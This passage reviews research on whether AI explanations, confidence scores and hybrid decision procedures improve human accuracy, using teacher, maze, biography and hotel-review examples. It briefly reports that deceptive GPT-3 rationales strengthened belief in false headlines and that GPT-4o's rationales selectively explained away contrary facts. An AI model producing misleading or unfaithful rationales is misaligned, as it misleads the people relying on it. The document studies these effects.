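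An explanation can improve people's decisions by teaching them something about themselves, even if they learn nothing new about the case. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found that explanations gave people a more accurate sense of their own ability, and that people then delegated to the AI more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from theirs, which made them less overconfident. People usually have their own idea of how the facts relate to the outcome, and *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, suggests that explanations let them compare it with the model's.

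The proof doesn't apply when the model has inputs the person can't see. If the teacher's screen leaves out attendance, a rationale that mentions it gives her a new fact. The person may also know things the model doesn't. *Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* concerns forecasts of how long operations will take, where physicians often have contextual knowledge that the AI lacks. A list of the model's inputs could remind a surgeon that the forecast doesn't account for an unusual complication, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

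### When to act on a flaw

People might also use an explanation to catch errors, by overriding the prediction whenever the explanation looks flawed. Suppose a model is right about 75 of 100 students, and its explanation looks flawed for 15 of those 75 (20%). The table shows what happens if a teacher overrides every prediction whose explanation looks flawed.

| Wrong predictions that look flawed | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Accuracy |
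|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 15 | 75% |
| 80% | 15 | 20 | 80% |

In the first row, flaws are three times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones, but acting on them gains nothing because right predictions are three times as common as wrong ones.

The general rule is the earlier condition for beating the predictor, with flaws now deciding the overrides. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, a the share of right predictions that look flawed and b the share of wrong predictions that do. With two possible answers, acting on flaws raises accuracy when (1 − p)b > pa, or:

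b / a > p / (1 − p)

When a predictor is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), overriding it whenever its explanation looks flawed would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 5.3% of right predictions had flawed-looking explanations, even if every wrong prediction had one. A flaw is therefore a good enough reason to reject a good predictor's answer only if its explanations rarely look flawed when it is right.

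Flaws can be useful well below this threshold if the teacher has a third option, such as referring a case to someone else. In the first row of the table, the prediction's chance of being right falls from 75% to 50% if there is a flaw and rises to about 86% if there is none. If she referred the 30 flawed cases to someone who knew the answers, accuracy would rise to 90%. Most experiments offer no such option, so they don't measure this benefit.

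On the LSAT questions, where rationales helped so much, the threshold was 1.5. Students with rationales corrected ChatGPT-5's wrong answers 4.4 times as often as they overrode its right ones. For students without rationales, the ratio was 0.7. The rationales seem to have helped these students see which answers to reject.

### Potential gains and actual gains

Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose three measurements for judging an explanation. The first is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the facts of the case, minus the best accuracy without them. This difference is the most accuracy an explanation could help someone gain from those facts. If it is small, there is little reason to test explanations on that task.

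The second measurement accounts for what people already know. Researchers collect the decisions people make without the explanation and calculate how accurately an ideal user could predict the outcomes from those decisions. They then calculate how much better the ideal user would do with the facts of the case or the explanation. The third measurement is the actual change in people's performance when they receive the explanation, as in an ordinary experiment.

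The ideal user's accuracy is hard to estimate when the cases are texts or images. Every hotel review is different, so a program could memorize which ones were fake and appear perfect. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar reviews, learning how often the reviews in each group are fake, and checking the result on reviews they had set aside.

They applied these measurements to the earlier experiments on fake hotel reviews and on the sentiment of book and beer reviews. The table compares the potential gains in accuracy over the prediction alone with the gains people achieved, both in percentage points.

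| Explanation | Potential gain | Actual gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels: similar reviews | About 10 | 8 (4 to 11) |
| Hotels: heatmap | About 15 | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Hotels: random heatmap | Not given | 7 (3 to 10) |
| Books: four formats | Almost none, except for highlights supporting the model's answer | 0 to 1 |
| Beer: four formats | Almost none | −2 to 0 |

Random shading helped people nearly as much as the heatmaps did, so most of the gain probably came from relying more on the classifier. The gain therefore doesn't show that people extracted two thirds of the useful information in the heatmaps. The potential gains apparently exclude what people could gain by copying the classifier, since that would have added about 25 points.

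The paper's rounded figures imply that an ideal user, who makes perfect use of the hotel reviews, would be right nearly every time. This seems optimistic, since a trained classifier misclassified 13% of them.

The sentiment results are more convincing. People could already judge these reviews well, and the explanations contained little information that their decisions did not reflect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say that their method would have predicted the disappointing results. This may be right, but they already knew the results when they did the analysis, and correctly predicting the outcome of a new experiment would be stronger evidence.

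They also tested explanations in an audit, where the question was about a model itself. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on comments that weren't toxic. The auditor read a text and one model's continuation of it, and had to say whether that model was the one trained on toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can label. The five versions of the explanation listed between one and five of the most important patterns.

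For an ideal auditor, the value of the list rose until it had three patterns and then levelled off, by which point it contained almost all the useful information available. But the actual auditor was another language model, Qwen3-14B, and its accuracy rose by only two points with three patterns and four points with five. The researchers conclude that much of the information went unused. The experiment doesn't show whether human auditors would use more or less of it.

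### Information that people don't already have

An explanation that repeats what a person already knows will not improve their decision, however accurate it is. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, therefore measure complementary information, which is what a signal adds to a person's own decisions:

complementary value = R(decisions and signal) − R(decisions)

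Here R is the best result an ideal user could achieve with the information in brackets. The idea is that people's decisions will vary with any information they use. This is reasonable when people give prices or probabilities, but less so when they answer yes or no. A teacher may consider a student's absences and still answer "pass", so her answer would not show that she had considered them.

Two signals can also be valuable together when neither is valuable alone. Suppose a prize is in the left-hand box if two coins match and in the right-hand box if they don't. You can work out where the prize is only if you see both coins, because one coin alone gives you no information about it. Similarly, an explanation that seems worthless by itself might help someone who can also see the case.

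Guo, Wu and colleagues used data on deepfakes (AI-generated videos of real people) to show how much information people can leave unused. In the data, 5,524 people judged videos before and after seeing a model's predictions. Their unaided judgements contained about 15% of the available information, and the model's predictions contained about 65%. After people saw the predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%. The model seemed to use flickering faces as a clue more than people did, so an explanation that pointed out the flickering might have helped.

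The researchers then designed an explanation to highlight what people were missing. Ordinary SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs, while their version divides the prediction's expected improvement over people's own guesses. An input that has a large effect on a predicted price can therefore get no highlight if people already account for it.

The researchers tested this on 421 Americans, who each priced 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. People first guessed each price from six facts about the house, then revised their guess after seeing a model's price. The researchers rescaled two of the facts, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, and called them "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little sense of them. One model used all six facts, while the other used only the four that people could understand. Adding noise to the first model made the two about equally accurate,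 with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

The table shows how many percentage points people's average error fell after they saw the model's predicted price. The highlights always appeared with ordinary SHAP values.

| Model | Price alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all six facts | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Uses four understandable facts | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the six-fact model, highlights reduced people's errors by about one point more than ordinary SHAP did (p = 0.002). This doesn't seem to be because people deferred more to the model. For the middle half of answers, the gap between the person's final price and the model's was about 3% to 25% of the house's actual price, and this range was almost the same with or without the highlights.

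With the four-fact model, people who saw the highlights did about one point worse than those who saw only the price. Averaged over the two models, the highlights made no difference. People did not do significantly better overall with the six-fact model (p = 0.56), although it offered them more than twice as much complementary information by the researchers' measure. Without explanations, they did slightly worse with the six-fact model than with the four-fact model.

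The result for the six-fact model is still encouraging because plain SHAP had no effect there, but the researchers created the missing information themselves by disguising two of the facts. Their tests also appear to treat each person's 12 prices as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Using the method elsewhere would require records of people's unaided decisions, with known outcomes, to find out what people usually miss.

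People may not want an explanation even when it would fill a gap in their knowledge. A second experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* found that people undervalued explanations that complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. They failed to think through how they would use an explanation.

### A person with limited attention

*Beyond the Black Box*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, models a person for whom paying attention takes effort and who studies a case only as much as seems worthwhile, unlike an ideal user, who takes in everything effortlessly.

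In the model, a predictor is either good and always right, or bad and right half the time, and the person can't see which. If the two types are equally likely, predictions are right 75% of the time. The person also sees an explanation, which can look sound or unsound. With probability ξ, it looks sound if the predictor is good and unsound if it is bad. The explanation is useless at ξ = 0.5 and a perfect guide to the predictor's quality at ξ = 1.

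Suppose that the person starts with no opinion about the answer, and that attention costs enough that they study until they are 88% sure. A bare prediction makes them 75% sure, so they study the case and end up right 88% of the time. A sound-looking explanation makes them surer. The predictor is then good with probability ξ, and otherwise still right half the time:

P(prediction is right) = ξ + (1 − ξ)/2 = 0.5 + 0.5ξ

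This exceeds 88% when ξ is above about 0.76, and the person then accepts well-explained predictions without studying the case. The figures below are calculated from the model's formulas. Effort is how much uncertainty the person removes by studying, compared with seeing the prediction alone.

| ξ | Accuracy | Follows a wrong prediction | Rejects a right prediction | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
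| 0.5 | 88.1% | 9.9% of cases | 2.0% of cases | 100% |
| 0.7 | 88.1% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 91.5% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 94.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 83% |

A mediocre explanation saves effort but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the person still studies every case until they are 88% sure. A better one improves accuracy by reducing over-reliance, though it slightly increases under-reliance. When an explanation reveals that the predictor is bad, the person starts again with no opinion and sometimes rejects a prediction that happened to be right.

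Good explanations can also create work. Suppose someone is so short of time that they stop studying a case once they are 77% sure of the answer. A prediction alone makes them 75% sure, so they study each case only briefly. If a perfect explanation then shows them which half of the predictions are no better than a coin toss, they have to study those cases from scratch. Their accuracy rises from 77% to 88.5%, but their effort more than triples. *Beyond the Black Box* warns that an explanation can add to a person's burden in this way just when they need it most.

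Explanations never reduce accuracy in this model. When an explanation is hard to follow, such as a long list of directions through a maze instead of a highlighted route, the person ignores it if the effort isn't worthwhile, and accuracy stays the same. In another version, even good predictors make more mistakes when their explanations look sound. The benefit of explanations then shrinks and can disappear, but they still don't reduce accuracy.

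This is because, in the model, the person always knows how far to trust the explanation. The medical students who treated GPT-4o as more accurate than it was would violate this assumption. Suppose the person who stops at 88% believes that ξ is 0.9, but the explanations are useless and look sound for a random half of the predictions. The person will accept those predictions unexamined and be right about only 75% of them. Overall accuracy will fall from 88% to about 82%. Boyacı and colleagues therefore describe what explanations can do for people who judge them correctly, and a fluent rationale is hard to judge.

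### Does a useful explanation have to be faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman agree with earlier work that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve people's understanding. They judge explanations by the decisions people make with them.

A faithful explanation can still mislead a person when the calculation it describes is bad, as happened with the apartment model's weights and the rationales for electricity forecasts.

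An unfaithful rationale can still contain true and relevant facts about the case. If GPT-4o writes that a student has never failed a class, a teacher who had overlooked this learns something useful, even if the fact played no part in the prediction. Similarly, a continuous path from the start of a maze to an exit proves that the exit is right, whether the model found the path before or after choosing the exit.

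But a teacher can't assume that the flaws in an unfaithful rationale are flaws in the prediction, because the rationale may leave out the model's real reason, whether good or bad. Flaws are informative only if they are more common when the prediction is wrong. That could be true even of unfaithful rationales, because a wrong answer usually has less evidence in its favour and should be harder to defend. A skilled writer can weaken this connection by selecting supporting facts and explaining away the others, as GPT-4o did with the manager who worked only 28 hours a week.

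Faithfulness matters much more when the question is about the model. A rationale that cites only a borrower's income might help a loan officer predict repayment, but if the model penalized the borrower for being a woman, the rationale would mislead someone checking for discrimination. Similarly, in the audit for toxic training data, an explanation that misdescribed the model's internal activity could lead the auditor to clear the wrong model.

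## When do explanations, or substitutes for them, raise accuracy?

Anyone can trace a route drawn through a maze to check it. Most explanations in the earlier experiments, such as highlighted words and SHAP contributions, offered no such check.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares useful explanations to solutions of puzzles that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

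Suppose an explanation lets a person see immediately whether a prediction is right. She accepts the right predictions and works out the other answers herself. If p is the predictor's accuracy and h is her accuracy on the cases it gets wrong, then:

accuracy = p + (1 − p)h

With p at 80% and h at 50%, she would be right 90% of the time. Even a predictor that was right only half the time would raise her accuracy to 75%. A predictor can therefore help even if it is less accurate than the person using it, as long as its mistakes are easy to see.

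Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations allowed this kind of checking. In the five cases where they did, people with explanations outperformed both the AI and unaided people. In 21 of the other 24, people with explanations did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people given only a prediction and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so knowing that an explanation had worked may have made them more likely to call it checkable. That would make the match between checkability and better performance look closer than it is.

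### Drawing the route through a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, with 731 people, that directly tested the effect of the effort needed to check an AI's suggestions. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The researchers simulated the AI and made 80% of its suggestions correct, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people in pilot studies.

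In the first experiment, people saw either the AI's suggested exit alone or the exit with the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. Highlights made no detectable difference to over-reliance in the small and medium mazes, but they reduced it in the large ones. In an exploratory analysis, they also raised accuracy in the large mazes.

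In the second experiment, people saw the same kind of route written out as directions, such as "left, up, right". They could have found the wall by following the directions, but they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation, presumably because following a long list of steps is nearly as much work as solving the maze.

The researchers then made the errors more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw these routes accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw them, and each saw about three wrong suggestions.

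People also checked more when they had more to gain. In the fourth experiment, a right answer earned either 1 cent or 50 cents, and over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus. Suppose that someone who spots an error then finds the right exit 70% of the time. With an AI that is wrong in 20% of cases, checking raises expected pay per maze by:

small bonus: 0.2 × 0.7 × 1 cent = 0.14 cents

large bonus: 0.2 × 0.7 × 50 cents = 7 cents

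Few people would study a large maze for 0.14 cents. In the last experiment, people chose between higher pay without an explanation and lower pay with one. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions.

Mazes are an unusually favourable task for explanations. Only one exit is right, so a complete route to any other exit must cross a wall. Under the flaw-rate rule, this means the explanation is flawed whenever the prediction is wrong, and only then. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), that developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much less work than doing the task.

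### Hard to solve or hard to check?

An experiment at LMU Munich seems to have found the opposite pattern. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, 2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and for about half, LIME also highlighted the words that counted most for and against that prediction.

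Zhang and colleagues measured a biography's difficulty by how much unaided people disagreed about it. Scores ranged from 0, when everyone chose the same profession (even a wrong one), to 1, when answers were spread evenly over the five professions. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the model had misclassified, with scores from 0.10 to 0.66.

Highlights made people less likely to accept wrong predictions for easy biographies. This benefit shrank as the biographies became harder (p = 0.039), and highlights may have slightly increased over-reliance for the hardest ones. The matching pattern in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.12). The differences between the two groups were also not significant when the researchers compared each group with unaided people at three levels of difficulty. The analysis covered only wrong predictions, so it can't show whether highlights raised accuracy overall.

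The tasks in the two studies are difficult for different reasons. A large maze takes more work than a small one, but it has one clear answer, and a highlighted route makes that answer quick to check. A biography is hard to classify when several professions seem plausible, even though it takes no longer to read than an easy one. Showing that the model relied on the word "research" would not help a reader decide whether the person was a professor or a psychologist.

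| | Quick to check with the explanation | Slow or impossible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to solve | Small mazes with highlighted routes: no detectable effect. Clear biographies with highlighted words: less over-reliance | Small mazes with written directions: no detectable effect |
| Hard to solve | Large mazes with highlighted routes: less over-reliance | Large mazes with written directions, and ambiguous biographies with highlighted words: no reduction |

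The results for small mazes and clear biographies still differ somewhat, possibly because the researchers kept only small mazes that all six of their test solvers got right, which left few errors for highlights to prevent. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that people followed some wrong predictions even on the easiest biographies.

Many decisions belong in the bottom right of the table. Nobody can verify today whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will reoffend. An explanation might help someone correct a misreading of the file, but it can't let them check the prediction the way a marked route lets them check the solution to a maze.

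### Evidence and argument

An explanation can offer evidence that the reader can check or an argument that the reader has to take partly on trust. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that answers a factual question with a passage from a trusted source. The reader can see whether the passage contains the answer. By contrast, highlighting the phrases that influenced a model's judgment of a beer review may look reassuring even when the judgment is wrong.

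Written rationales have helped people outperform the AI on some tasks but not others. Four of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table involved written rationales, for trivia, Wikipedia questions and multiple-choice questions. In two of those four, people could also interact with the AI, which may have helped them ask about whatever they doubted. Written rationales did not help people outperform the AI at predicting stock prices or answering questions about long documents. People might be able to check a rationale about a long document, but only if they were prepared to search the document.

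A language model's fact-checks can mislead people who have to rely on its word. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which people judged political headlines with ChatGPT 3.5's comments on them. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it expressed uncertainty about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false. If uncertain answers count as wrong, it was right 52% of the time. Readers could have overruled the model if they had a link to a reliable report of the event, but better wording of the same doubts would not have helped them do so.

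This distinction also fits the experiments on deceptive explanations, where GPT-3's reasons strengthened belief in false headlines. It is less clear how to offer evidence in a field such as medicine. Zhang and colleagues mention one project that gave clinicians references to medical literature alongside an AI's recommendations, and another that explained heart diagnoses with diagrams of murmur sounds. Doctors already use both to check each other's suggestions or their own, but that does not establish that either makes doctors more accurate. A paper about the average patient also cannot show that a diagnosis is right for a particular patient.

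### The case for more than one answer

An explanation that supports only the predicted answer leaves the reader to think of the objections. Showing the case for each possible answer might help the reader notice a weak prediction. On the LSAT questions, for instance, rationales that commented on all four options helped students a great deal.

In Bansal and colleagues' study, people who saw highlights for both possible answers seem to have been about one percentage point less accurate than people who saw them only for the model's answer, for both beer and book reviews. This estimate is based on the ranges in Berger and colleagues' re-analysis. Differences this small could easily be chance, but they offer no support for showing both sides.

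The format may matter less than whether the reader can decide between the two cases. A student can compare a comment on an LSAT option with the argument on the page, but the radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses had to choose among them using the knowledge they already had.

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Each system can win by pointing out the other's mistakes, which could make the answers easier to check. But if one system calls a quotation misleading and the other denies it, the judge needs to see the source. Without it, the judge may choose whichever side writes better, and could be right less often than by following the more accurate system.

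The AI could instead give no recommendation and help people explore and evaluate several hypotheses, an approach that Zhang and colleagues attribute to Tim Miller. This leaves people no answer to copy, but it also withholds one that is often right, so it makes most sense when people are about as accurate as the predictor or have information that it doesn't use.

### Learning from outcomes

People who find out whether each decision was right can learn when to doubt the predictor, even if they can't verify individual predictions in advance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, looked for this effect in the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only ten of the studies gave outcome feedback in any condition. The typical study had no practice trials, and the median number of decisions was 30.

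The table compares people using an AI with either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. Differences are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Conditions | Number of results | Difference from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and explanations | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| All conditions with feedback | 98 | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
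| All conditions without feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |

Among conditions with explanations, those with feedback scored 0.60 standard deviations higher than those without it, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. If the standard deviation were ten points, this would be a large benefit of six points. Without explanations, there was no clear sign that feedback made a difference. The researchers suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn to verify the AI's reliability.

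This is plausible, but none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback. Those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that people were relatively good at. The results pointed in the same direction when the researchers adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time, but ten studies are too few to rule out many other explanations.

The comparison also doesn't show what the explanations contributed. Bansal et al. and Alufaisan et al. both gave feedback after every answer, and explanations made no significant difference in either experiment. An experiment that randomly assigned both feedback and explanations could separate their effects.

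Feedback is also hard to provide outside the laboratory because outcomes may arrive late or, as in some bail decisions, not at all. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder. Practicing on old cases with known outcomes would avoid the delay, if those cases resemble the new ones.

### Showing how unsure the model is

A confidence score tells people which predictions most need checking, which an explanation often fails to do. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 students. It is confident about 60 of them and right about 57, and unsure about the other 40 and right about 23. A teacher could follow the confident predictions and judge the other 40 students herself:

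if she is right about 70% of those 40: 57 + 28 = 85

if she is right about 50% of them: 57 + 20 = 77

The score raises accuracy only if she is more accurate than the model on the cases where it is unsure. Cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, so her accuracy over all students is a poor guide to her accuracy on them.

Experiments suggest that displaying a model's confidence is easy but doesn't reliably raise accuracy. Everyone who had the model's help in the beer experiment saw its confidence scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed. Seeing probabilities helped the medical students in some ways but hurt them about as much in others. Across the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither confidence scores nor explanations enabled people and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone.

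When people greatly underrate a model, telling them its overall accuracy can help as much as an explanation, as it did with the hotel reviews. Overall accuracy doesn't show which predictions are wrong, so knowing it helps by making people rely on the model more.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

People and AI can also contribute to a decision without the person seeing the AI's prediction. *Beyond AI advice* tests a method called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person judges the case independently and that judgment is final.

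Let h be the accuracy of each person and p the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that there are two possible answers and that everyone's errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one:

accuracy = hp + h(1 − p)h + (1 − h)ph

If people are right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, their combined accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%. With the same AI and people who are right 51% of the time, it is only 66.0%.

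| Each person's accuracy | Cases in dispute | AI right in disputed cases | Tree | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 79% | 66.0% | 80% |
| 66.7% | 40% | 67% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 70% | 38% | 63% | 82.6% | 80% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 89.6% | 80% |

The tree and the AI give the same answer whenever the first person agrees with the AI, so only the disputed cases can separate them. The tree therefore wins if the second person is right about those cases more often than the AI is. Rearranging the formula turns this into a condition on the odds of being right:

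(h / (1 − h))² > p / (1 − p)

If an AI is right 80% of the time, its odds of being right are 4 to 1, so people need odds better than 2 to 1, or an accuracy above two thirds. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they need an accuracy above 81%.

Errors are rarely independent, though. If people and the AI find the same cases confusing, they will agree on wrong answers that nobody reviews. For the beer reviews, where people were right 82% of the time and the model 84%, the formula predicts 92% accuracy for the tree. Its actual accuracy was close to the 89% reached by people who saw the prediction and a confidence score. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that when people's errors closely match both each other's and the AI's, the tree can't beat both the AI and a majority vote of three people.

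### How the tree compared with explained advice

*Beyond AI advice* compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets, including skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes and rearrests. The tree was more accurate on all of them, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. People with AI advice who had first disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time. The second person in the tree, who had no first answer to defend, chose the correct AI's answer 71% of the time.

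When the AI was wrong, the advised people kept their own correct answers 80% of the time, while the second person sided with the correct first person only 47% of the time. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right more often than wrong.

It is less clear that the tree beats the AI alone. Across the ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with the first person and was right in 21% of cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. The second person therefore produced right answers in this share of all cases:

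0.21 × 71% + 0.13 × 47% ≈ 21%

Always siding with the AI in disputes would also have been right in 21% of cases. On these rounded averages, the tree was no more accurate than following the AI, although it did better on some datasets and worse on others.

In 16 further comparisons, people saw explanations. The tree was more accurate than they were in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero in only four of those 11. In three of the four, people saw only highlighted words or similar reviews, without the AI's prediction. In the fourth, dermatologists diagnosing melanoma saw a prediction with an explanation, and the tree's advantage was between 0.5 and 4.7 points.

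All three of the tree's losses came from the hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than chance, so a second person could not reliably settle a disagreement. The tree was about four points less accurate than people who saw the prediction and a heatmap, and six points less accurate than people who saw the prediction and its overall accuracy.

The researchers tested the tree by pairing up answers that unaided people had already given, so nobody knew that they were breaking a tie. A doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree might take more care or try to guess which answer came from the AI. The tree also uses more labour than ordinary advice, since 20 to 49% of cases needed a second person. A fairer test would give the advised group the same amount of extra help.

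An organisation can reduce that drawback by choosing the second person well. If the first person is right 60% of the time and an expert 85%, the tree with an 80% AI reaches 0.48 + 0.44 × 0.85 ≈ 85%, and the expert sees only 44% of cases. The organisation can also adjust the AI to make fewer of the errors it most wants to avoid. A skin clinic could set the AI to miss few melanomas and let doctors review the additional false alarms.

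### When to follow the predictor

When a decision has two possible answers, always following the predictor is likely to be most accurate if people are much less accurate than it is, can't easily check its answers and have no relevant information that it lacks. If the predictor is right 75% of the time, people whose errors are independent of its errors must be right more than about 63% of the time for the tree to be worth using. The more their errors overlap with the predictor's, the more accurate they need to be.

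This assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad, and that the predictor's accuracy is known and still holds. A model that was right about 75% of last year's students may do worse after the school changes its exam.

Suppose the school's teachers are right about 60% of students and its model about 75%. If the school only wants accurate predictions, it should follow the model, and adding a fluent rationale or a second teacher's opinion is unlikely to make them more accurate. The teachers' time would be better spent looking for information missing from the records, such as a student's recent move out of home or an illness since the last entry.
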